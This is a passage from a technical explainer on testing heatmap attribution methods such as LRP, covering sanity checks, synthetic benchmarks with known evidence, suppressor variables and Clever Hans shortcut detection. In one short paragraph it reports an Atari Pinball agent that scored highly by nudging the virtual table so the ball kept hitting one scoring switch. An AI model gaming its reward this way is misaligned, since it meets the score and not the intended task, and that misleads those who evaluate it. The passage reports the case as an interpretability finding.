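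The popular setting α = 2 and β = 1 converged too, even though the theorem doesn't cover its matrices, which contain negative entries. A likely reason is that in units with many inputs, each input gets only a small share of the unit's relevance. Suppose a unit has 100 contributions of +1 and 98 of −1. With this setting, each positive input gets 2% of the relevance and each negative one about −1%. LRP-0 divides each contribution by the net sum of 2, so the shares are +50% and −50%. Large shares of opposite sign can keep two maps different, while many tiny ones mostly average out.

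A matrix with larger negative entries shows the effect. If a unit receives contributions of 3 and −1, LRP-0 gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5. With the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] in every layer, relevance is still conserved, but the gap between the two classes doubles with each layer and reaches 32 after five. LRP-0 therefore avoids convergence but inherits the gradient's noise. Avoiding convergence also doesn't guarantee a useful map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that LRP-0 marked largely the same areas for "dog" and "cat" on VGG-16.

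DeepLIFT doesn't converge because the version that Sixt and colleagues tested tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other through negative weights. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. LRP-γ approaches the z+ rule as γ grows, so a large γ should bring back some of the problem, although they didn't test this.

Composites, which use LRP-0 in the upper layers and the αβ rule further down, partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the upper layers could make one area of the map stronger and another weaker, but couldn't change which details stood out within an area. That fits Kohlbrenner and colleagues' composite maps, which separated the dog from the cat. Such a map can show which animal counted towards a class without showing which of its features did. On ResNet-50, even the composites converged across the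 whole image. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to spread relevance over the whole grid.

### Subtracting the map for everything else

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed that LRP maps hardly depended on the class being explained. They used the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer and the z+ rule above it. On AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, the maps for the three most probable classes were almost identical, and so was a map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class highlighted both animals.

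Their repair, contrastive LRP, computes a second map for the opposite of the class and subtracts it:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

Here R is the ordinary map and R_dual is the map for, say, "not zebra". One version computes R_dual by spreading the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes, and another by reversing the signs of the weights that lead to the zebra's logit. R and R_dual start from the same total, so conservation makes them comparable. The parts they share cancel, and in the zebra photograph only the zebra remained.

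Gu and colleagues also replaced a 9 × 9 patch around the highest point of each map with average pixel values and recorded how far the activation for the correct class fell:

| Network | Random point | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | LRP | Contrastive LRP (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.209 / 0.203 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.376 | 0.448 | 0.371 | 0.384 / 0.391 |

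In a narrow test that looks at only one point per map, contrastive LRP was clearly better than ordinary LRP on AlexNet and slightly better on VGG16, where guided backpropagation beat both. A second test checked whether the strongest parts of a map fell inside a box around the object. Contrastive LRP did much better than ordinary LRP on this test with both networks.

Subtraction recovers whatever difference between the maps remains after they converge. In the two-unit example, the maps after five layers become (0.00032, 0) for the first class and (0, 0.00032) for the second. These look distinct when rescaled for display, but the difference they show was a tiny fraction of either original map. Sixt and colleagues therefore don't accept contrastive LRP as a solution to the convergence. They also reject Gu and colleagues' explanation that inactive ReLUs and pooling layers determine where relevance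 can go, whatever the class, because LRP-0 has to follow the same routes and doesn't converge.

### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues defended the methods that had failed. Most of the six had also worked on the paper that introduced LRP. They first noted that guided backpropagation and LRP did badly under randomisation, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in a test that covered the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred patches.

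Their first explanation is that the similarity measure rewards noise. Part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, so that this factor is about 0.8. Now add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map. The covariance stays at 0.8, the variances rise to 4, and the factor falls to about 0.2. The method appears to have become much more sensitive to the network's weights, although the only thing added was noise. Pure noise does best of all.

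Measurements in the original paper support this. To calibrate their measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random masks and found an average SSIM of 0.00027. The test counts low similarity as a pass, so a random number generator would pass almost perfectly. Running the generator twice on the same network would expose it, because the two maps would differ. This check wouldn't catch a shattered gradient, which looks like noise but is the same every time.

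The remaining arguments concern what randomising the upper layers leaves intact. The network can be split into trained lower layers φ and randomised upper layers g, so that its output is g(φ(x)). If φ doesn't respond to some pixel, neither does the whole network, whichever weights g has. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel no relevance before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five sets of random weights. LRP still marked a flagstick, a golf ball and the outline of a fish, and still left grass and the surface of a lake mostly blank. Strictly, the argument covers only pixels that have no effect on φ's output, and grass probably does affect it.

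Skip connections, also called residual connections, preserve more when a layer is randomised, because a block with one outputs h + F(h), and randomising F leaves the block's input h unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated. If the output hasn't changed much, a faithful heatmap shouldn't either.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a randomised unit has equally many large and small inputs, and the large ones are at least ten times the size of the small ones. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, Binder and colleagues' formula gives a probability of about 3% that the small ones contribute more. With a hundred small inputs for every large one, that probability rises to 25%. The formula applies to a single unit, and the extension to whole heatmaps is based on examples.

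Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to the network's parameters. They conclude that the test can show whether randomising the parameters changes a map at all, but can't rank two methods whose maps both change. That seems right, because some similarity between the maps is legitimate and noise lowers the similarity score, so nobody knows what score a faithful method should get.

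### Why a map that ignores the class can do well on occlusion

The reply doesn't answer the finding that the maps barely depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues didn't randomise anything when they explained "cat" and "dog" for the same photograph, so skip connections and surviving activations are irrelevant. Some overlap between the maps is reasonable, because the lower layers may filter out the background for both classes. But those layers respond to both the cat and the dog, and under the matrix argument the maps should be nearly identical whatever the upper layers do with that information. SSIM's preference for noise doesn't explain the similarity either, since noise can only make two maps look less alike, and these had an SSIM close to 1.

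Heatmaps can do well in occlusion tests even if they mark the same object for every class, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object and covering it lowers the predicted class's score. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such datasets are one reason why the problem went unnoticed for so long. Occlusion could expose the problem only on images with evidence for several classes, if one checked that covering the regions marked for each class lowered that class's score more than the others.

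SSIM favoured the noisier maps, but the occlusion test may have favoured the smoother ones, as other removal tests do. Binder and colleagues don't consider occlusion a perfect criterion.

Whether class insensitivity matters depends on what the heatmap is used for. Sixt and colleagues think a map of low-level features may be good enough for a brain scan with signs of Alzheimer's disease throughout and no evidence for a competing diagnosis. But maps from the z+ rule alone can't show why a network chose one class over another. A simple precaution is to compute the map for a second class and compare the two. If they are nearly identical, the method may be insensitive to class. If they differ, the difference may only be noise.

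### Revised randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task instead of the similarity measure. It placed two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate network to name each one. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked the correct object for each network, and their maps looked different for a random network. The paper concludes that the outcome of the original test depends on the data, and that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. But two networks trained for different tasks can differ in every layer, so guided backpropagation could pass this two-object test and still ignore the last layer of a single network.

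In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. Besides noise and the order of randomisation, they criticised how the original test rescaled each map by its minimum and maximum, because these values vary almost arbitrarily between methods. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2022 reply.

Their first revision, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces the noise in the heatmaps. It computes heatmaps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, averages them, and does the same for the randomised network. It also randomises from the input upwards, so that no trained features remain in the lowest layers. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the gradient methods score considerably worse, while the scores of the z+ rule and guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between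 any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains some of the gap between the methods, but apparently not most of it.

The second revision, Efficient MPRT, drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and asks how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

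To compute the entropy, it sorts the map's values into bins and measures how evenly they are spread. Suppose 70% of the pixels fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly across the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is 0.47. Pure noise is about equally disordered before and after randomisation, so it should score close to 0 instead of ranking first.

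This measure is weak because entropy does not depend on where the values are in the map. If a map marked the cat for the trained network and an equally large patch of sky for the random one, the score would be 0 even though the map had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset. The rankings changed a lot between the original test and Efficient MPRT. Guided backpropagation, which had failed most clearly in 2018, ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad under Efficient MPRT. No method was best in every setting. A random heatmap ranked lower than under the original test, but it was not always last, because LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad did slightly worse in some settings.

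They then used MetaQuantus, the procedure for testing metrics described in the previous section, to see which version was most reliable. Across 16 settings, Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine, Smooth MPRT in seven and the original test in none. The margins were often tiny, as in one VGG-16 setting with scores of 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. The highest score in any setting was 0.74 out of 1. Every explanation method they tested, including the z+ rule, passed the yes-or-no test because every map changed to some degree. Passing this test evidently doesn't rule out class insensitivity.

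Researchers still use the original test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it, along with the shuffled-label version, to networks that locate objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the original procedure on a new image transformer, randomising from the top and correlating the maps without their signs. The maps changed a great deal, which the paper presents as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which would also be true of a noisy map that marked the wrong regions.

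## Do heatmaps find the right evidence when the answer is known?

Because there is no correct heatmap to compare against, researchers can build or alter images so that they know in advance where the relevant evidence is. Unlike removal and randomisation tests, this approach can leave both the image and the network unchanged during the test, but it relies on the trained network actually using that evidence.

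### Scoring a map against the object

An older version of this test uses real photographs in which people have drawn a box or an outline around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if the pixel with the highest value lies inside the object that the network predicted. Another common score, intersection over union, keeps only the pixels above a threshold and divides the area they share with the box by the total area that the pixels and the box cover together.

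Both scores, like the box scores that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used to compare LRP rules, assume that the network relied on the object rather than its surroundings. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek mention classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that reported a "herd of sheep" in a green, hilly landscape with no sheep. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass, a faithful map marks the grass and gets a lower score.

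Intersection over union also favours maps that fill the whole object. Suppose a network recognises a cat by its head, which makes up a fifth of the cat. A map of the head alone scores 0.2 against the cat's outline, while a map of the entire cat scores 1. The pointing game doesn't have this fault, but even a method that always points to the centre of the photograph does well at it. These scores measure plausibility, which is how well a map matches what a person would have marked.

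### Questions about synthetic scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek wanted images in which only some objects matter and the background gives no clue to the answer. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each scene has 3 to 10 geometric objects of different colours, materials, sizes and shapes on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct heatmap should mark that sphere. The software that draws the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere.

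Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones. The network they explained answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They scored each heatmap in two ways:

- *Mass accuracy* is the share of the total relevance that lies on the target object.
- *Rank accuracy* takes the K highest-ranked pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the object, and gives the share of them that lie on it.

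A heatmap that marks only the cat's head could get perfect mass accuracy but not perfect rank accuracy, which still depends on how much of the cat's outline the heatmap fills.

The table gives average scores for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column counts relevance on any object, whether or not the question was about it.

| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, any object |
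|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ rule with bounded-pixel rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, z+ rule throughout | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP ranked first, but its results depended heavily on the choice of rule. A composite with LRP-ε in the last three layers did about as well as the best version or slightly worse. LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly, which isn't surprising given how close it is to gradient × input.

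These are also best-case scores. For each method, Arras, Osman and Samek tried several settings and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, and reported whichever scored highest on the benchmark. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with the black baseline its inventors used. It reached the scores in the table when the baseline was the average colour. Someone explaining a real network can't tune a method this way, because the right evidence isn't known. For mass accuracy, the best way of combining channels was generally to square the values, which exaggerates the contrast in a map. If the relevance is 2 on the object and 1 on an equal area outside it, the object holds two thirds of the relevance before squaring and four fifths afterwards. Samek is also one of LRP's developers.

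The test assumes that the network looks at the target object. For colour questions it nearly has to, because the colour is visible nowhere else. When Arras, Osman and Samek restricted the test to those questions, the scores of the three best methods changed by no more than 0.02, so the other simple questions are probably not very different. Complex questions are harder to judge. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", one could count only the cube as relevant, or the objects to its left as well. The researchers drew up several answer keys of different strictness and left out counting questions, on which the network was less accurate. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 with the strictest key and 0.91 with a more generous one.

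The results contradict earlier tests. Guided backpropagation was among the better methods here, although it had failed the original randomisation test and done worse than random in ROAR. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test but came last here, partly because its map is coarse. On large objects, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Arras, Osman and Samek also saw no sign of the convergence that makes maps from the z+ rule ignore the class. Their network had 12 layers, and they suggested that the convergence might matter only in networks with a very large number of layers.

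### The right object whatever the answer

Sixt and Landgraf tested that suggestion. They trained the same type of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy on CLEVR, and computed 1,000 sets of maps with the z+ rule. Each set had a map for the correct answer, a map for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "cube" instead of "sphere") and a map for a different question about the same image. The relevance moved to other objects when the question changed, but there was no visible difference between the maps for the correct and wrong answers.

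They trace this to how the network processes the question. It turns the image into an 8 × 8 grid of features, forms all 4,096 pairs of grid cells, and attaches a summary of the question to every pair. Because the network learned to process images and questions together, cells that match the question get stronger activations in later layers. The z+ rule follows those strong activations back to the right object, whichever answer it starts from.

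CLEVR-XAI can't detect this because its answer key depends on the question, not the answer, so a method that ignores the answer completely can still get a perfect score. The rerun doesn't invalidate LRP's scores, because the maps did find the right object, and evidence for "sphere" and for "cube" should lie on the same object anyway. Arras, Osman and Samek also argue that an ordinary image classifier detects the same features for every class until its last layer, so some similarity between maps is natural. But the rerun does refute the idea that only very deep networks are affected. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained only the final layers for a new task, a z+ map would stay the same and could not explain the new model.

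### Making the network depend on a planted feature

CLEVR gives the network good reason to use the target object, but in many other benchmarks a network can get the right answer from more than one feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared heatmaps between pairs of networks, where a given feature is supposed to matter more to one network than to the other. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network trained to name backgrounds can ignore a foreground object even if that object always goes with the label. They also examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the backgrounds matched the labels perfectly. Its creators took the background to be the true explanation, but a network could classify the images from the animals, the backgrounds, or both.

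Their remedy is to spoil the original evidence:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels become coin tosses and the birds say nothing about them.
2. Plant a feature in every image with a positive label. It can be a watermark, or a blur, noise, a change of brightness or a shift of hue in part of the image.
3. Train a network on the altered images and check its accuracy.

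A network that ignores the planted feature is right only half the time on average. Its chance of classifying at least 190 of 200 test images correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the feature. Zhou and colleagues count as relevant the whole region where the feature could appear, even in images without it, because a missing watermark is evidence for the negative label.

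They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them passed 95% accuracy. In those networks, practically all the relevance should fall inside the planted region, but none of the five methods they tried came close consistently. SHAP did best, putting on average 69% of its relevance inside regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would put 40%. As accuracy rose during training, the networks must have relied more and more on the planted feature, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a steady increase. SHAP also worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although people most need help finding the faint ones.

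When r is above 0.5, the birds regain some predictive value, and the Shapley value measures how much credit the planted feature should get. If r = 0.8 and the network is always right, the planted feature alone gives an accuracy of 1, the birds alone give at most 0.8, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, the planted feature raises accuracy by at least 0.35 and the birds by at most 0.15, so the planted feature should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but it followed this pattern only for watermarks.

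Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached more than 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using these articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received just 8.6% of its attention weight. This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as a heatmap in such a network. It doesn't show that the network overlooked the articles, because a recurrent layer had already mixed information from neighbouring words before the network applied the attention weights.

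Neither experiment included LRP, so these results don't show how it would perform, but the design would suit it well. For example, the subject–verb test that Arras, Puri and colleagues ran on language models depended on the assumption that the network relied on the subject. Random labels and a planted word would remove the need for that assumption.

*AttributionLab* (2023) argues for testing in a fully synthetic setting, which may look primitive but can reveal a method's faults before anyone depends on it. But even complete knowledge of a network has limits as a standard for judging maps. We know every weight of the two-input network in the earlier sections, yet four LRP rules gave four different maps for it. These tests can more easily show that a map marks the wrong place than that it assigns the wrong amounts of relevance.

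### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) determine the right evidence from the trained network instead of the data. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a part, they render the bird again without it, which leaves no hole in the image to fill. The training images also include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts allow, so such birds are not new to the network.

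One test removes each part in turn, such as the beak, and records how far the logit falls. It then checks whether the relevance a heatmap puts on each part ranks the parts in the same order. Other tests remove all the parts that a map marks as important, or all the rest, and check whether the answer changes. A test of class sensitivity, which CLEVR-XAI lacks, uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, say the beak and wings for one and the tail and feet for the other. It checks whether the map for each species favours the parts that species shares with the bird.

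Among the 24 combinations of network and method that Hesse and colleagues tested, a variant of LRP that Chefer, Gur and Wolf designed for image transformers had the second-highest overall score. The highest was for BagNet, a network that is easy to explain with a heatmap because it evaluates small patches of the image separately. This is a good result for LRP, but the study included no other version of it, so the score doesn't show how well the z+ rule or the composites work on convolutional networks. Scores also depend on the network. Methods tested on both VGG16 and ResNet-50 consistently did better on VGG16, and some changed places in the ranking.

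All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods find the important areas but can't measure how important each one is, or that a heatmap is too crude a summary of the network. Part of the problem may also be the reference ranking, which is based on leave-one-out scores. These scores undervalue duplicate information, and the birds have plenty of it. The 9 tails and 6 wings alone give 54 combinations for 50 species, so a network can often identify the species without the beak. When removing any of several parts barely lowers the logit, the order of those small drops doesn't mean much.

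### Inputs that only cancel noise

The difficulty so far has been that a network may ignore evidence it was supposed to use, but it can also use inputs that carry no evidence. Statisticians call an input a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the answer but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues' model that adds two numbers, described in the first section, contained one.

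*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* works with an example from 2014. One sensor measures a signal plus noise, and a second measures only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, f = x₁ − x₂

The model f recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 3, and LRP-0 gives them relevances of 4 and −3. But x₂ contains no information about the signal. In the next table, the signal stays at 1 and only the noise changes.

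| Noise | x₁, x₂ | Output | LRP-0 | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 3 | 1 | (4, −3) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| −3 | −2, −3 | 1 | (−2, 3) | (0, 1) |

With a noise of 3, the z+ rule seems to solve the problem only because x₂ happens to count against the output. With a noise of −3, the z+ rule gives all the relevance to the uninformative sensor, and LRP-0 counts the informative sensor as evidence against the answer.

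Ignoring small values doesn't help either. If the noise in the two sensors has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, the best linear model weights x₂ by −c·s₁/s₂ relative to x₁. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the useless sensor gets 2.4 times the weight of the useful one, with the opposite sign. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the useless sensor a non-zero value. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same for LRP and deep Taylor decomposition in simulated data.

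The methods that give x₂ exactly zero use statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, called the pattern, takes the covariance between each input and the model's output. Here the output is the signal, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂. Deep Taylor decomposition can also give x₂ zero if the root point is the noise. At (3, 3) the model's output is 0, and the actual input differs from that point by 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, so the map is (1, 0). PatternAttribution (2018) estimates such root points from data. The theory permits this choice, but Sixt and Landgraf showed that it also permits nearly any other.

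Whether (4, −3) is a bad heatmap depends on what we think it describes. It is misleading as a description of the data, because a doctor who sees a large value on x₂ may conclude that x₂ is related to the disease and may even try to treat it, which would not help the patient. Haufe and colleagues add that a model can give weight to an attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs. For example, if a blood value rises with age in healthy people, the model might use age to subtract that effect. A heatmap that marks age would then be poor evidence that the model treats age as a sign of illness.

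The map describes the model correctly, because the model does subtract x₂. If the second sensor breaks and reports 0, the output jumps from 1 to 4, and a map that gives x₂ zero would mislead an engineer looking for the fault. The pattern has the opposite weakness, since it credits any input that varies with the output. If a third sensor measured the signal perfectly but had a weight of zero, the pattern would mark it as important although the model never uses it. For a heatmap that claims to explain a network's decision, it seems right to judge it as the engineer would, by whether it shows the inputs the network uses.

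It is hard to estimate how common suppressors are in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* expects their frequency to differ greatly between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

Pixels unrelated to the label can still help a network, and this may already affect the benchmarks above. Zhou and colleagues assume that relying on such pixels can only hurt accuracy, so they count all relevance outside the planted region as an error. But a good network could well compare part of a photograph with the rest to detect that the part is unusually bright, and a faithful map would then mark the rest too. Detecting a watermark needs no such comparison. In CLEVR-XAI, LRP put about 11% of the relevance on objects that the question wasn't about, and integrated gradients put 26%. Some of that may be error, and some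 may be the network using neighbouring objects to determine whether a sphere is tiny.

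## Can heatmaps help people find a network's hidden mistakes?

In the benchmarks with known evidence, researchers planted a cue and checked whether a heatmap marked it. Someone examining a real network doesn't know which cue to look for, or whether there is one. The network may rely on a cue that is in the data by accident, answer correctly in every test, and then fail in use. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

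### A tag in the corner of the horse photographs

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network first trained on the much larger ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics about small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. LRP also works on this model, although the maps are coarser.

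The two models recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model. But the deep network's heatmap marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap marked the lower left corner, where a small source tag gave copyright information. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, in both the training and test images. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags in the years researchers had used the benchmark.

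Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images to check what the map suggested:

- When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The deep network's output hardly changed.
- When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse.

These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because they show what the model does even if we don't trust LRP. The heatmap was useful because it suggested which edit to try.

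The Fisher vector model also recognised boats by the water under them. It treated a shipwreck on land as strong evidence against "boat", and boats below the horizon got negative relevance because they hid some of the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the model learned such shortcuts partly because it computes separate statistics for different areas of the image, so it can easily learn what tends to appear in one corner. The deep network had already learned from ImageNet what horses and boats look like.

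Heatmaps also helped researchers find a loophole in a computer game. A network that played Atari Pinball scored far better than people do, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network nudge the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over the same scoring switch, which would soon have ended the game on a real pinball machine.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

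Nobody can inspect every heatmap for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person has to look at only a few examples of each kind:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them with spectral clustering, which works from the similarities between pairs of maps.
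4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many distinct groups there are.

Four heatmaps can illustrate the last step in a simple version of spectral clustering. Suppose the first two have a similarity of 1, the last two also have a similarity of 1, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Let W be the matrix of these similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The eigenvalues of D − W are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. If the similarity between the two groups were 0, exactly two eigenvalues would be zero, one for each group. Two small eigenvalues followed by a jump therefore suggest two groups.

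SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network. The network takes square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added a strip of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. When they changed the padding, the network's output for aeroplanes changed a lot.

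The aeroplane case is good evidence that heatmaps can reveal a cue nobody suspected. The maps were made with the αβ rule, with α = 2 and β = 1 in every layer. Sixt and colleagues later found that maps made with this setting hardly change with the class. The aeroplane finding still holds because the original researchers confirmed it by changing the images.

A person still has to decide what each of SpRAy's groups means and whether it is a problem. SpRAy probably works best on cues that stay in one place, because it compares the maps position by position. It put the same tag into two groups when the shape of the photograph changed. A cue that appears in every image of a class might not form a separate group.

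Later work has made SpRAy easier to use on large datasets. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) plots an intermediate result of the clustering in two dimensions, with similar heatmaps close together, so that people can explore it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy on handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. This confirms that SpRAy can find a strong cue, but this colour cue was much more obvious than a strip of padding.

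### Models that learn without labels

Many models now learn from unlabelled data, and developers build other systems on top of them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines such models with methods based on LRP and reports that Clever Hans behaviour is widespread among them. A single flawed model can pass its shortcut on to many applications built on it.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found the behaviour in models that learn what normal data look like and flag whatever deviates. Every detector in the study relied on the wrong features in at least some cases, each in its own way. Combining several detectors reduced the problem. The study measured this reliance by comparing heatmaps with annotations of the correct pixels, so an error in a heatmap could count as an error by the detector.

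### Eye movements in brain recordings

In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in LaBraM, a transformer trained on 2,500 hours of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used AttnLRP for the model's attention layers.

They first trained the model to detect heartbeats, a task where they knew what to expect. Each heartbeat leaves a trace in the EEG that is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. Nearly all the relevance fell on the closest electrode, Iz.

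They then trained the model to tell which fist people were clenching or imagining clenching. In two of five training runs, it classified new people with more than 70% accuracy, while the other three runs stayed near chance. In the unsuccessful runs, the heatmaps mostly marked electrodes near the eyes. During the experiment, a target on the left or right side of a screen showed people which fist to use, so the model may have learned to detect people glancing at the target.

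The successful runs looked suspicious too. Their maps marked electrodes at the sides of the head, closer to brain areas that control the eyes and face than to those that control the hands. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues checked this by training the model 20 more times with each of three sets of electrodes:

| Electrodes available | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 66.4% |
| Only ten near the face and eye areas | 63.5% |
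| All except those ten | 58.4% |

Ten of the 64 electrodes were almost as good as the full set, which supports what the heatmaps suggested. But the results varied a lot between runs, and removing ten electrodes elsewhere might also have lowered accuracy. The experiment can't show whether the useful signal came from eye movements or from something else those electrodes picked up.

The brain maps in the study are averages over many recordings, so Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues checked whether averaging made them less faithful. In the best model for the fist task, they replaced the signals of ten electrodes, one after another, with an average signal. The order came either from each recording's own map or from the averaged map, which gave one fixed order for all recordings. The table gives the AOPC, adapted to measure how far the output moved towards an undecided result.

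| Order of removal | LRP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Each recording's own map | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| One averaged map for all recordings | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Removing electrodes at random gave 0.05, so the averaged LRP map was much better than chance but only about half as good as the individual maps. Averaging maps to look for a general strategy loses much of the information about single decisions.

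Even a faithful map of an EEG model's decision can be hard to interpret. When a model predicted how excited people felt during a virtual reality experience, its maps marked electrodes over a brain region involved in movement. That could reflect excitement, or the thumb movements people used to report it. The pattern didn't appear when the model predicted how pleasant the experience was, although people reported this with their thumbs too. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore see reason to investigate a link with excitement. But the model was only about 55% accurate at predicting excitement, so it may not have learned much of a strategy for the maps to explain.

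### When nobody suspects the cue

Success stories don't show how often heatmaps fail to reveal a shortcut, because the shortcuts they miss stay hidden. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with networks whose flaws they had created themselves. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

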